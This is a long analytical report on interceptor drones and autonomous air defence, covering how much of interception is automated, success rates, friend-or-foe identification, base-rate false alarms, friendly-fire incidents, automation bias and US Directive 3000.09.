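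SkyFall demonstrated the P1-SUN's guidance at a launch site in central Ukraine, using a lightweight copy of a Shahed as the target. The software marked the copy with a green square long before the pilot could have spotted it. The pilot told the system to follow the target, let go of the controls, then pressed a button to strike. This supports the claim that software shortens the search for a small shape on a screen. But SkyFall chose the place and the target, and it claims only dozens of combat strikes with this software, out of thousands of interceptions overall.

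A later version, the P1-SUN JetKiller, shot down a jet-powered Geran-5 in September 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *SkyFall's P1-SUN JetKiller interceptor destroys Russian Geran-5 jet-powered drone*. SkyFall, which supplied a video, said the crew had used the company's remote-control system. If so, people still took part in intercepting one of the fastest drones in the war.

In July 2026 F-Drones presented a version of its LITAVR interceptor that RBC-Ukraine called the first fully autonomous multicopter interceptor in the world. The label is misleading, because only the flight is fully autonomous and an operator must approve the interception. The interceptor needs only a target's coordinates from a radar to take off, chase the target and lock on to it. It then slows down a few hundred metres away and follows the target until the operator clicks "Intercept".

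This pause gives the operator time and a close view, which a faster launch or a better radar cannot provide. However, a propeller-driven Shahed flies another kilometre for every 20 seconds the operator waits. The interceptor must also be faster than its target. The delivered version of LITAVR reaches 350 km/h, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h*, so it could follow an ordinary Shahed but not a Geran-5 at full speed.

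Merops is an American system from a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its winged interceptor costs about $15,000 and flies at up to 282 km/h. The pilot brings it to within sight of the target, and it then attacks by itself. It can also home in on a target when jamming has cut its links. If the pilot has chosen a particular drone, this counts as human approval. If several drones are in view and the software picks one, part of the selection is automated. The published descriptions do not make clear which happens.

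Of the systems in the table, Yolka is the most directly aimed at small front-line drones. A Russian soldier launches the 1.3-kilogram craft by hand, and it chases a drone up to three kilometres away at up to 230 km/h. At top speed, a flight to maximum range takes about 47 seconds. Russian media describe it as "fire-and-forget", meaning the soldier chooses the target but does not have to steer after launch. Its makers have not published how the guidance works, so it is unclear whether the software would select a new target if Yolka lost the first one and another drone came into view.

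### The claim of 95 per cent automation

In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced a system that automates 95 per cent of the interception process, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed. Censor.NET reported in *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* that an operator watches the targets move, selects one and gives the command to strike. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed, recognises it and locks on. DroneXL, citing the New York Times, reports that the maker is MaXon, a young company in the Brave1 programme, and that its winged interceptor costs about $3,500 and needs one operator pressing two buttons. A Ukrainian special-purpose unit made the first confirmed kills in the Kharkiv region on 8 June. Neither report gives the number of launches or misses.

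Fedorov did not explain what he was measuring. He cannot have been counting steps, because one step out of seven is already 14 per cent. He may have meant time. If an interception takes five minutes and the operator spends 15 seconds selecting the target and ordering the strike, software does the work for 95 per cent of the time. The operator makes the whole decision to attack in the other 5 per cent. The system is therefore semi-autonomous, and would become an autonomous weapon if software made that decision too.

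The MaXon system supports the argument that automation eases a shortage of pilots. An operator who needs 15 seconds per target could approve 60 attacks in a quarter of an hour, enough to send two interceptors after each of 30 drones. Removing the operator would therefore do little more to ease the shortage unless the attack were larger. But when the defender first detects an FPV drone at 600 metres, those 15 seconds decide whether the interception succeeds. The MaXon system has shot down Shaheds, which usually leave the defender enough time, so its results provide little evidence on whether automation is needed for speed.

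DroneXL asks what will happen to the steps people still perform when hundreds of Shaheds arrive faster than operators can approve attacks on them. At 15 seconds each, 2,000 approvals would take one operator a little over eight hours, or 100 operators five minutes each. Operators could manage that if the drones were spread evenly among them. If most of the drones came past one town, software could send the approval requests to operators elsewhere, as long as communications held up.

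The systems also differ in when the operator orders the strike. According to Fedorov, the operator does so before the interceptor's camera has found the Shahed. The operator selects a radar track, and the software later decides which object in the camera image matches it. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) states that ground radar typically places a target to within a few hundred metres. If two aircraft are flying inside that area, the software decides which one the interceptor hits. LITAVR's operator gives the final order after the lock and can see the object first. LITAVR therefore leaves more of the decision to a person than the system Fedorov describes, although LITAVR is presented as "fully autonomous" and the other as 95 per cent automated.

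Even full automation may need little new technology. DroneXL writes that the industry itself admits human confirmation is now an ethical choice rather than a technical necessity. Interfax-Ukraine reports that by October 2026 Fedorov's new interceptor had shot down two Geran-5 drones near Kyiv, though it was not yet fully autonomous. Fedorov hopes it will eventually need no operator. Its first confirmed kill came one month after development began.

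### How often interceptors succeed

Three figures for early 2026 seem to contradict each other. DroneXL, citing The Economist, reports that Ukraine destroyed a record 1,704 Shaheds in January, 70 per cent of them with interceptor drones. StrategyPage's *Spectacular Ukrainian Interceptor Drones* (2026) reports that interceptors accounted for a third of the Russian drones destroyed. It also reports that interceptors flew 6,300 sorties in one recent month and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, about one for every four sorties.

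These figures have different denominators. The 70 per cent figure is a share of the Shaheds that Ukraine destroyed, and the one-third figure is a share of all destroyed drones, including other types. Neither counts the drones that got through or the interceptors that missed. Only the one-in-four figure measures how often a launched interceptor destroys a target.

All three figures can be true at once. Seventy per cent of 1,704 Shaheds is about 1,190. The 1,500 kills match the commander-in-chief's total for February, and if they were a third of all the drones destroyed, the overall total was about 4,500. If the two months were similar, interceptors destroyed about 1,190 of 1,700 Shaheds and about 310 (11 per cent) of the 2,800 other drones. That split is reasonable if jamming and guns dealt with most of the decoys.

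The 4,500 cannot include the small drones at the front, because the defence ministry's count for all types comes to about 41,000 a month.

The number of sorties also confirms that Fedorov's 33,000 interceptor kills for March came from a wider count. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 per cent from February to March. That would bring February's 6,300 sorties to about 9,800 in March, and 33,000 kills would mean more than three per sortie. Fedorov's total presumably includes kills by drones that the sortie count leaves out, such as ordinary FPV drones that crews flew into other small drones.

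StrategyPage also says that two-thirds of interceptions destroy their targets, which fits one kill in four sorties only if "interception" means something narrower than a sortie. If it means a flight that reached its target, about 2,250 of the 6,300 flights did so, and 1,500 of those ended in a kill. The other 4,050 would have failed earlier, for instance because the pilot never found the target or the battery ran low. Most failures would then have happened before the final approach, and better terminal guidance could have prevented only a minority of them. StrategyPage names no source for any of these numbers, so this is only a possible explanation.

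Even at 4.2 sorties per kill, the interceptors used would cost less than a Shahed. At StrategyPage's price of $4,000 each, they would cost about $16,800, while DroneXL's price range for a Shahed starts at $20,000. The cost is lower if crews recover some of the interceptors that find no target, as LITAVR's pilots can.

### Rates since the arrival of jet-powered drones

The early figures come from fighting against propeller-driven drones. Harasym and colleagues found that the share of drones Ukraine intercepted began to fall in June 2026, as jet-powered drones became common.

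In October, Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of conventional Shaheds and 66 per cent of jet-powered ones, according to General Staff figures in UA.NEWS. The overall rate was 75 per cent, which implies that about 60 per cent of the drones launched were jets. In the last full week of November, Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of the jets. Vivdych (2026) calculated in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that 255 jets still got past the defences that week, along with roughly 70 other drones. Jets therefore made up almost 80 per cent of the drones that Ukraine failed to stop.

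These rates combine the results of aircraft, missiles, guns, jamming and interceptor drones. The rates improved from October to November while Ukraine was introducing faster interceptors, but the General Staff did not say how many jet-powered drones each type of weapon had shot down. The new interceptors were still in development. After one shot down a jet-powered Shahed in a test, President Zelenskyy said parts of its control system needed more work, according to Mediafax's *Zelenski*.

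For drones closer to the front, the General Staff reported that Russia launched 7,947 Lancets and Molniyas between 29 October and 4 November and that Ukraine shot down 7,225 of them, or 91 per cent. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) notes that the figures cover only one week and do not show which weapons shot the drones down. Both types have wings, so the figures also do not cover small quadcopter FPVs.

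### Whether automation raises the success rate

No published comparison isolates the effect of automation on interception. The closest figures seem to be those for Merops. DroneXL reports a confirmed hit rate of 95 per cent in Ukraine, but doesn't explain who confirmed it or whether it covers every launch. The difference between that rate and the 24 per cent for interceptors in general can't be credited to software, because Merops costs several times as much as most Ukrainian interceptors and has its own sensors, and its rate may leave out flights that never found a target.

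Later evidence on Merops is mixed. In November 2025 Brigadier General Curtis King of the US Army said Merops accounted for about 40 per cent of the Shaheds shot down. But Russian operators had begun to fly their drones differently, which disrupted the targeting software. A system's hit rate may therefore not last once the enemy has studied it. A year later, sources in Romania's defence ministry told the press that Merops had failed to shoot down drones in a recent incident.

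SkyFall's figures cannot settle the question either, because the company counts successful AI-assisted strikes but not attempts, which leaves no way to calculate a success rate. Even with that rate, a simple comparison with manual flying could mislead. An army may give its newest interceptors to its best crews, and crews may use the software mainly in clear weather and fly by hand when clouds interfere with it.

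A fair test would use the same type of interceptor, crews and radar, turn the guidance software on for a random half of the flights, and count every launch. By a standard calculation, about 230 flights with the software and 230 without would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 24 to 36 per cent. If the 6,300 sorties were flown in February, Ukrainian crews made about 460 flights roughly every two days. LB.ua reports that Brave1 and the defence ministry recently held large trials of automatic guidance modules, but those were for attacks on moving ground targets.

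### Recent flight experiments

Academic papers report failures more openly, though their experiments take place under much easier conditions. Van Hamersveld and colleagues tested a winged interceptor with learned control software at a former Dutch air base, using virtual targets that existed only in the interceptor's camera picture. The interceptor succeeded in five of six attempts against a stationary target and four of eight against a moving one.

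The researchers then used a real winged drone as the target, which flew a rectangular course at an altitude of 90 metres while its pilot tried to dodge. The interceptor succeeded in three of six attempts. In one failure it chased a bird or another aircraft, which the people watching the camera feed had also mistaken for the target. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent.

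The criterion for success was also looser with the real target. In the virtual tests, the interceptor had to pass within three metres. In the three successful attempts against the real drone, the distances estimated from video were 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The pilots took over at the end to avoid a collision, and the researchers think the last two estimates are too high.

The real target flew at about 54 km/h, less than a third of the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed. The interceptor's top speed was about 144 km/h, so it could not have caught a Shahed from behind. People aimed the interceptor at the target and confirmed the detection before switching on the software. The experiment therefore tested the final approach, in daylight, without the search that seems to cause many failures in combat. In simulation, the success rate fell from 83 per cent in a chase from behind to 58 per cent in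 a head-on approach, the only kind that today's slower interceptors can use against a jet at full speed.

*Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a target closer in size to an FPV drone. The defending drone moved sideways and up or down, like a goalkeeper, to stay between the attacker and a protected area. A person flew a small commercial quadcopter towards the defender in a 40-metre hall. In one 105-second flight, the defender had a valid detection of the target in 92.2 per cent of camera frames.

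That number measures how reliably the software detected the target. Yousuf and colleagues report no interception rate, because the outcome depended on how the person flew and on when somebody stepped in for safety. They also limited the defender's sideways speed to 1.6 metres a second. An FPV drone flying at 30 metres a second would cross the hall in 1.3 seconds, and in that time the defender could move about two metres sideways.

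## Telling hostile drones from everything else

Software can steer an interceptor perfectly and still destroy the wrong aircraft, so the argument for automation depends on machines identifying targets well enough. To identify a target, the defender must make three separate judgements: that the object is a drone rather than a bird, that it belongs to the enemy, and that attacking it at that spot is lawful and safe.

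A crew must make three judgements before attacking, and each needs different evidence. Shape, sound and radar echo can show that an object is a drone. To learn whose it is, the crew needs a coded reply, a neighbouring unit's flight plan or enough tracking to see where it came from. To judge whether they may attack it there, they need their orders, a map of what lies underneath and some idea of what the drone is carrying. An accuracy figure for image recognition usually covers only whether an object is a drone, or at best which model it is, so a program with a perfect score could still attack friendly drones.

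Recognising a drone flying towards Kyiv as a Shahed is strong evidence that it is Russian, but a small quadcopter above a trench could belong to anyone.

### Drones built from the same parts

Both armies build FPV drones from the same kinds of commercial motors, frames and cameras, so the two sides' drones often look and sound alike. Their radio signals can be just as similar. In Baker's *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic*, a Ukrainian drone operator says units sometimes jam their own aircraft because many Ukrainian drones use the same frequencies as enemy ones.

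Larger drones cause confusion too. In January 2026 radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov posted a video of a Ukrainian interceptor crew destroying a Switchblade 600, an American-made attack drone on its way to hit Russian forces. According to UNIAN's *"Дружественный огонь" ценой $300 тысяч*, the crew had mistaken it for a Russian V2U. Beskrestnov did not blame them, because the two models look very similar, pilots have little time and commanders often demand results. He said crews had also shot down Ukrainian long-range drones worth $300,000 each. Other pilots make the opposite mistake, letting a Russian drone fly home because they don't recognise it and think it might be an expensive Ukrainian one. A stricter rule for opening fire would save more Ukrainian drones but also let more Russian ones escape.

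Troops often don't try to tell hostile drones from friendly ones. In interviews with Business Insider, which UNIAN relayed in May 2026, Ukrainian soldiers said they sometimes had no choice but to shoot at any drone they saw, jam every radio-controlled drone nearby or cut the cable of a fibre-optic one. One said everybody in his unit carried scissors to cut the cables. Mykyta Rozhkov of the manufacturer Frontline Robotics thought it might be better for soldiers to shoot down anything that looks like a drone and is flying at them from less than 100 metres away. A drone travelling at 30 m/s would cover that distance in about three seconds. He called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front, though nobody seems to know how many drones Ukraine loses this way.

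Russian units have similar trouble and shoot down some of their own drones, according to United24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, which cites The Moscow Times. Commanders often fail to tell mobile gun crews where friendly drones will fly, and some soldiers pass off the wreckage as Ukrainian to claim a reward. United24 Media is Ukrainian and state-backed, so it has an interest in making Russian forces look bad, but any army that pays soldiers for downing drones would create the same incentive.

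Crewed military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal with a coded reply. Ukraine has developed a similar system for drones, called UA DroneID. Odessa Journal's *'Aerorozvidka' and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe* describes it as a system for secure identification and for coordinating flights in real time. Ukraine's Delta battle-management system also has a layer that tracks the country's own drones, and some crews message neighbouring units before they fly.

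A correct reply to an identification request shows that a drone is friendly, but silence doesn't prove that it is hostile. The drone's transmitter may have failed, its unit may never have fitted one, or jamming may have drowned out the reply. Suppose 50 friendly and ten enemy drones are flying over a sector, and 90 per cent of the friendly ones reply correctly. A defence that attacked every silent drone would attack all ten enemy drones and five friendly ones, so a third of its attacks would be mistakes.

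### How many alarms are wrong

The share of alarms that are false depends on how many harmless objects are in the sky as well as on the quality of the recognition software. The table shows how software that catches 99 per cent of hostile drones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else would perform on a quiet day and in a raid.

| | Quiet day | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Objects tracked | 1,000 | 250 |
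| Hostile drones among them | 20 | 200 |
| Hostile drones flagged | 19.8 | 198 |
| Harmless objects flagged | 19.6 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are wrong | about 50% | about 0.5% |
| Hostile drones missed | 0.2 | 2 |

In general, if p is the share of objects that are hostile, r the share of hostile drones that the software catches and f the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp]

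The software is equally good in both cases, but it could mistake any of 980 harmless objects for hostile drones on the quiet day and only 50 in the raid. An army might reasonably let it open fire automatically during the raid, but on the quiet day it would attack almost as many harmless objects as hostile ones. To cut false alarms on the quiet day to 5 per cent of all alarms, the software would have to flag only about one harmless object in 1,000, about 20 times fewer than it does now.

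People also have more time to check alarms on a quiet day. At 30 seconds each, one operator could check all 39 alarms in about 20 minutes. The raid's 199 alarms would take about 100 minutes, but the raid might last only 15. Human checking is therefore most practical on quiet days, which is also when it prevents the most mistakes. But an FPV drone detected late leaves only a few seconds for checking, even on a quiet day.

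The 2 per cent error rate also depends on what the harmless objects are. Software that rarely mistakes a bird for an enemy drone may often mistake a friendly FPV for one, and a test against birds would not reveal this. If the 50 other objects in the raid were all friendly FPVs and the software flagged 60 per cent of them, 30 of its 228 alarms would be wrong, or 13 per cent. The calculation also gives a false alarm over a bird the same weight as one over a helicopter with people aboard.

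Many drones fly over the border between Texas and Mexico, and most of them are not bombs. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern US border in the last six months of 2024, or nearly 150 a day (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *Our heads are exploding*). Cartels routinely use drones there to carry drugs and watch border agents. On 25 February 2026 (Reuters, 2026), the US military used a laser to shoot down a small drone that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency.

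Two weeks earlier, that agency had itself fired the same type of laser at a supposed cartel drone. Several reports said the target was a Mylar balloon (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*). The military later used a laser to disable three drones along the border, which Texas Public Radio called a successful intercept (*U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*, 2026). These incidents are too few to give an error rate, but false alarms are to be expected where hostile drones make up a small part of the traffic.

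### Crewed aircraft shot down by mistake

Several of the most serious recent mistakes happened during attacks, when, judging by the example, most alarms are right. On 2 March 2026, while Iran was attacking Kuwait with missiles and drones, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data also list the jets as friendly-fire losses.

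Automation was probably not to blame for the downing of the US F-15s. People familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). A former US fighter pilot told the magazine which checks should have prevented it. A pilot first queries the other aircraft's transponder and, if no friendly code comes back, flies close enough to identify it by sight. Even an aircraft with its transponder off has to show hostile intent before anyone may attack it. The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

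In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The carrier's group had shot down two such missiles and two attack drones that day, amid reports of more drones in the air. The Navy's inquiry, quoted by Task & Purpose, nevertheless found the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent".

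Russia may have made similar mistakes. Militarnyi's *Russian Mi-8 Lost on October 1 After Being Shot Down* (2026) relays a single Telegram channel's claim that a Russian fighter crew mistook a helicopter for a Ukrainian drone during a large attack and shot it down, killing the three people aboard. Hromadske's *Russia downs own Su-30SM jet over Crimea while repelling drone attack* relays a claim that Russia also shot down one of its own fighter jets, but the only source is the Ukrainian navy, which is at war with Russia.

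A raid can mislead people about which base rate applies. During the attack in the Red Sea, a fast object approaching the ships might well have been a missile, but nearly everything on the route that aircraft used to return to the carrier was American. A captain who judges aircraft on that route by the last few targets, or a program designed to do so, will overestimate the chance that they are hostile.

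The best-documented failures of supervised automation happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot, an American air defence system that can engage missiles automatically while its crew watches, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Its software classed a British Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the Tornado did not answer the friend-or-foe query. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its system indicated a ballistic missile. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot received a warning from his instruments that a radar was targeting him, fired at it and hit a Patriot battery. No one was injured in that strike.

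The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a very small error rate would mean shooting down friendly aircraft.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to save the Tornado. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts it at less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If the inquiry is right, lack of time was only part of the problem, because the crew also needed a reason to doubt what the screen showed.

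Changing an automated system's mode can also amount to a decision to fire. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the commander in the Navy jet case ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, and that they fired because they were set to do so automatically.

### Debris and missed interceptors

Even a correctly identified drone can cause damage where it falls. If an interceptor disables a Shahed flying at 50 m/s and an altitude of 1,000 metres, the wreck would fall for about 14 seconds and could travel some 700 metres further, ignoring air resistance. A quadcopter hit while flying at 30 m/s and an altitude of 50 metres could travel nearly 100 metres. A defender protecting a town would therefore want to intercept drones well outside it, but engaging them earlier leaves less time to identify them.

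Software can check a map of built-up areas before it attacks. It is much harder to judge whether to shoot down a drone over houses or let it fly on, perhaps towards a power station, when nobody is certain where it is heading or what it is carrying.

A downed drone can still be dangerous. In July 2026 an American sergeant died during the controlled detonation of a downed attack drone at Erbil Air Base in Iraq, according to the U.S. Army's *DoW announces death of USASMDC Soldier in Iraq* (2026).

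Weapons that miss their targets also fall to the ground. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, something smashed the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki, though nobody was hurt. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that it was a missile from a Polish F-16 whose guidance had failed, and the minister responsible for the security services later said that everything pointed to a missile fired by Polish aircraft.

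Interceptor drones are smaller, but they miss far more often. If only about one sortie in four destroys a drone, the other interceptors return or come down without a kill. Bower and Martire write that crews may have to bring an interceptor home with its explosive primed. Their course taught pilots to approach on a path clear of friendly troops, in case the radio link or a motor failed. An automatic defence launching many more interceptors would need rules for where the unsuccessful ones go. A false alarm would also send up an armed aircraft, even if someone called off the attack in time.

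### What a supervisor can do in a few seconds

A person supervising an automated system can prevent its mistakes only by noticing them. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments in front of them were correct.

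Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect, leading people to ignore some alarms. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, students worked on a demanding task while responding to alarms that were right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly half if half were real. If soldiers did this on the quiet day in the example, without checking each alarm, they would engage only about ten of the 20 hostile drones, although the software had flagged nearly all of them.

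Both experiments used students on simplified tasks, so the percentages don't apply to trained crews. An operator who trusts the system too much should slow down and look for contrary evidence, while one who has started ignoring its alarms needs fewer and better ones.

Some of the extra alarms come from poor design. In Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, an interview paid for by the defence company L3Harris, a company representative says a system may produce ten alerts for one object when several sensors detect it. At that rate, the quiet day's 39 alarms would become nearly 400. The company sells software that merges the alerts, but independent researchers see the same problem. Doroftei and colleagues recommend showing operators how uncertain and how old the information is. An operator who sees only a plain red square around an object has no reason to question it. The researchers also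 recommend basing alerts on both the severity of the threat and the system's confidence.

An operator who approves every alarm only adds delay. On the quiet day, such an operator would authorise attacks on about 20 harmless objects, and the log would still show that a person had approved each one. An army could test whether its operators check alarms by mixing known false alarms into exercises and counting how many they reject. It would also need to count how many correct alarms they reject, because operators who reject both at the same rate are not telling hostile drones from harmless objects.

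Americans for Responsible Innovation wants at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal attack. Its essay draws on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, which found that people needed at least about three seconds to grasp the situation and kept improving up to about seven. The group acknowledges that five seconds might not have saved the Tornado.

The proposal exempts defences against incoming munitions, because they have to act too fast. That would leave a large gap, since the exemption would also apply when an aircraft is misidentified as a munition. The Patriot had classed the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Gettysburg's crew had identified the F/A-18 as one, so neither aircraft would have had the five seconds. The exemption would probably also cover many FPV drones flying at their targets.

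### The case that machines would make fewer mistakes

People make serious mistakes too, as the Gettysburg and Kuwait cases show, and exhaustion can make them more likely. On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The Associated Press' *Preliminary probe suggests drone that killed troops in Jordan was confused* reported that officials at first thought the troops had mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time. The later Army inquiry found something different, according to *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan*, a Washington Post account reposted by Ammon News.

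An unknown object appeared on the radar screen at 5:31 a.m., but the crew were watching the American drone land. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered the base to take cover, and the explosion came at 5:35. Some soldiers on watch recalled two objects that they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter. The night crew had been working 12-hour shifts, and the inquiry listed "cumulative exhaustion" among the causes. The radars also did not classify objects as drones. Software that did could have drawn attention to the object with several minutes left to act.

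People are also worse at spotting things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. On the quiet day in the example, one object in 50 is hostile, so a person watching all 1,000 objects might miss far more than the software's 1 per cent.

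These results favour letting software search and a person check what it finds. On the quiet day, about half the flagged objects are hostile, which matches the condition in which the volunteers missed only 7 per cent of the tools. If that rate held, the software and the person together would catch about 18 of the 20 hostile drones, and the person would reject many of the false alarms. The software alone would catch nearly all 20 but attack about as many harmless objects. The comparison is rough because recognising a tool in an image is easier than telling whose drone is on the screen.

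The right test would compare a particular machine's errors with those of a real crew working at night, under attack, with the same sensors. If the machine made fewer mistakes with friendly drones and crewed aircraft, and missed no more attackers than the crew did, keeping a person in the decision because people seem safer would lead to more deaths. Nobody seems to have published such a test for interceptor drones. It would need repeating, because armies change their drones every few months and the recognition software may not have been trained on the newest friendly model.

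Software errors also tend to repeat. If a program mistakes a new model of friendly drone for an enemy, every interceptor running it may attack that model until someone notices, whereas an exhausted crew may misidentify a single drone. An average error rate doesn't show this difference, because it is the same whether the mistakes are spread over a year or all happen in one night.

The attack on Tower 22 is a stronger argument for automating warnings than for automating the decision to fire. The base had only electronic defences against drones, so it could not have shot this one down, but its soldiers could have gone to the bunkers if they had been warned. A false alarm would have disturbed their sleep, whereas firing on a misidentified aircraft can destroy it.

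### Permission given in advance

When there is no time to judge each drone, a commander can decide beforehand what the defence may attack. Air forces already do this with weapon-control orders. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. In the earlier example, that would include the five friendly drones that failed to reply.

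The commander can limit permission for automatic attacks to an area, a period and a type of target. An order might allow them for 20 minutes, within an area of a few square kilometres, below 200 metres and only against objects the size of a small drone. The size limit should protect a helicopter if the sensor measures size correctly, but it does not protect a friendly FPV drone.

Time limits reduce mistakes however good the recogniser is. Suppose a friendly aircraft strays into the box once every ten hours on average. The chance of a visit during a 20-minute permission is about 3 per cent. If the permission lasted four months, the defence could expect nearly 300 visits. Making the box smaller also reduces the number of visits. But the commander has to know roughly when and where the attack will come, and has no such warning of fibre-optic drones that wait beside a road for hours.

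Closing the airspace reduces the number of harmless aircraft inside it, so an aircraft detected there is more likely to be hostile. After the Texas shootdown, American regulators barred most pilots from an area around Fort Hancock until 24 June. Altman and Newdick report that medical and rescue flights could still enter if they contacted air traffic control, which would coordinate with the military.

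An airspace closure works only if everyone entitled to fly knows about it and the defenders know who has permission, and it doesn't keep out birds or balloons. In a joint statement, the agencies said the drone was "seemingly threatening" and flying "within military airspace". Its presence there may have made it look more suspicious, but it belonged to an agency working with the military on the same border.

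Advance permission still lets a commander judge whether an attack is likely, whether friendly aircraft should be there and whether people live underneath. An officer with an hour to telephone neighbouring units may judge this better than an operator with six seconds. But the commander cannot judge an aircraft that nobody expected. If a friendly drone loses its link and drifts into the box, or a helicopter carrying wounded soldiers makes a detour through it, the order applies to it as it would to anything else that fits the description.

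Such detours become more likely during an attack, when permissions are widest. Fighters take off to chase drones, and aircraft returning from missions need somewhere to land. Militarnyi suggests that the Russian helicopter was in the air because its unit was moving it out of the drones' path. A commander who uses a normal day's traffic to estimate the risk will therefore underestimate it.

A supervisor who can halt all attacks at once provides some protection if the halt comes quickly. During the Gettysburg incident, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. Most interceptor drones would have reached their targets by then. A small friendly drone has nobody aboard to radio a warning like that, and its pilot may learn of the mistake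 only when the video stops.

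## Whether defence can be an exception to limits on autonomous weapons

A commander who allows an air defence system to fire for 20 minutes at anything small and fast inside a marked area has left the choice of each target to software. The United States requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, but it already exempts supervised defences of this kind when they protect bases and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. When the Pentagon wrote the exemption in 2012, the obvious examples were missile systems on ships and at bases. An interceptor drone can fly 25 kilometres and has much in common with the drones that attack trucks, so calling it defensive does less to limit what it can do.

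### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that the people who command and operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, but does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 U.S. government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The briefing adds that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually or choose what each shot hits. The commander's 20-minute order could therefore satisfy the directive even if nobody looked at any of the drones the system destroyed.

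Other requirements limit what a weapon can do after the order. It has to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator. An interceptor that has followed a target out of its area and lost its radio link can't get that input, so it would have to break off. The military also has to test how each weapon performs against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and lawyers have to review the weapon. The directive allows for some mistakes. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

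Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. It needs a second approval before the military puts it into service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

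It is unclear how often this review takes place. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. When campaigners asked about it in 2023, the Pentagon would not comment on specific weapons.

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode don't need the senior review, so the defensive exemption matters only when software selects the targets. None of the named interceptor systems compared earlier clearly counts as autonomous, and American equivalents of most of them would not need the exemption.

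Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", but a general class of target or a particular model doesn't count as one. Twelve Shaheds on a radar screen could be such a group. An interceptor ordered to attack any Shahed that comes over tonight would be selecting its own targets, because the order describes only a model.

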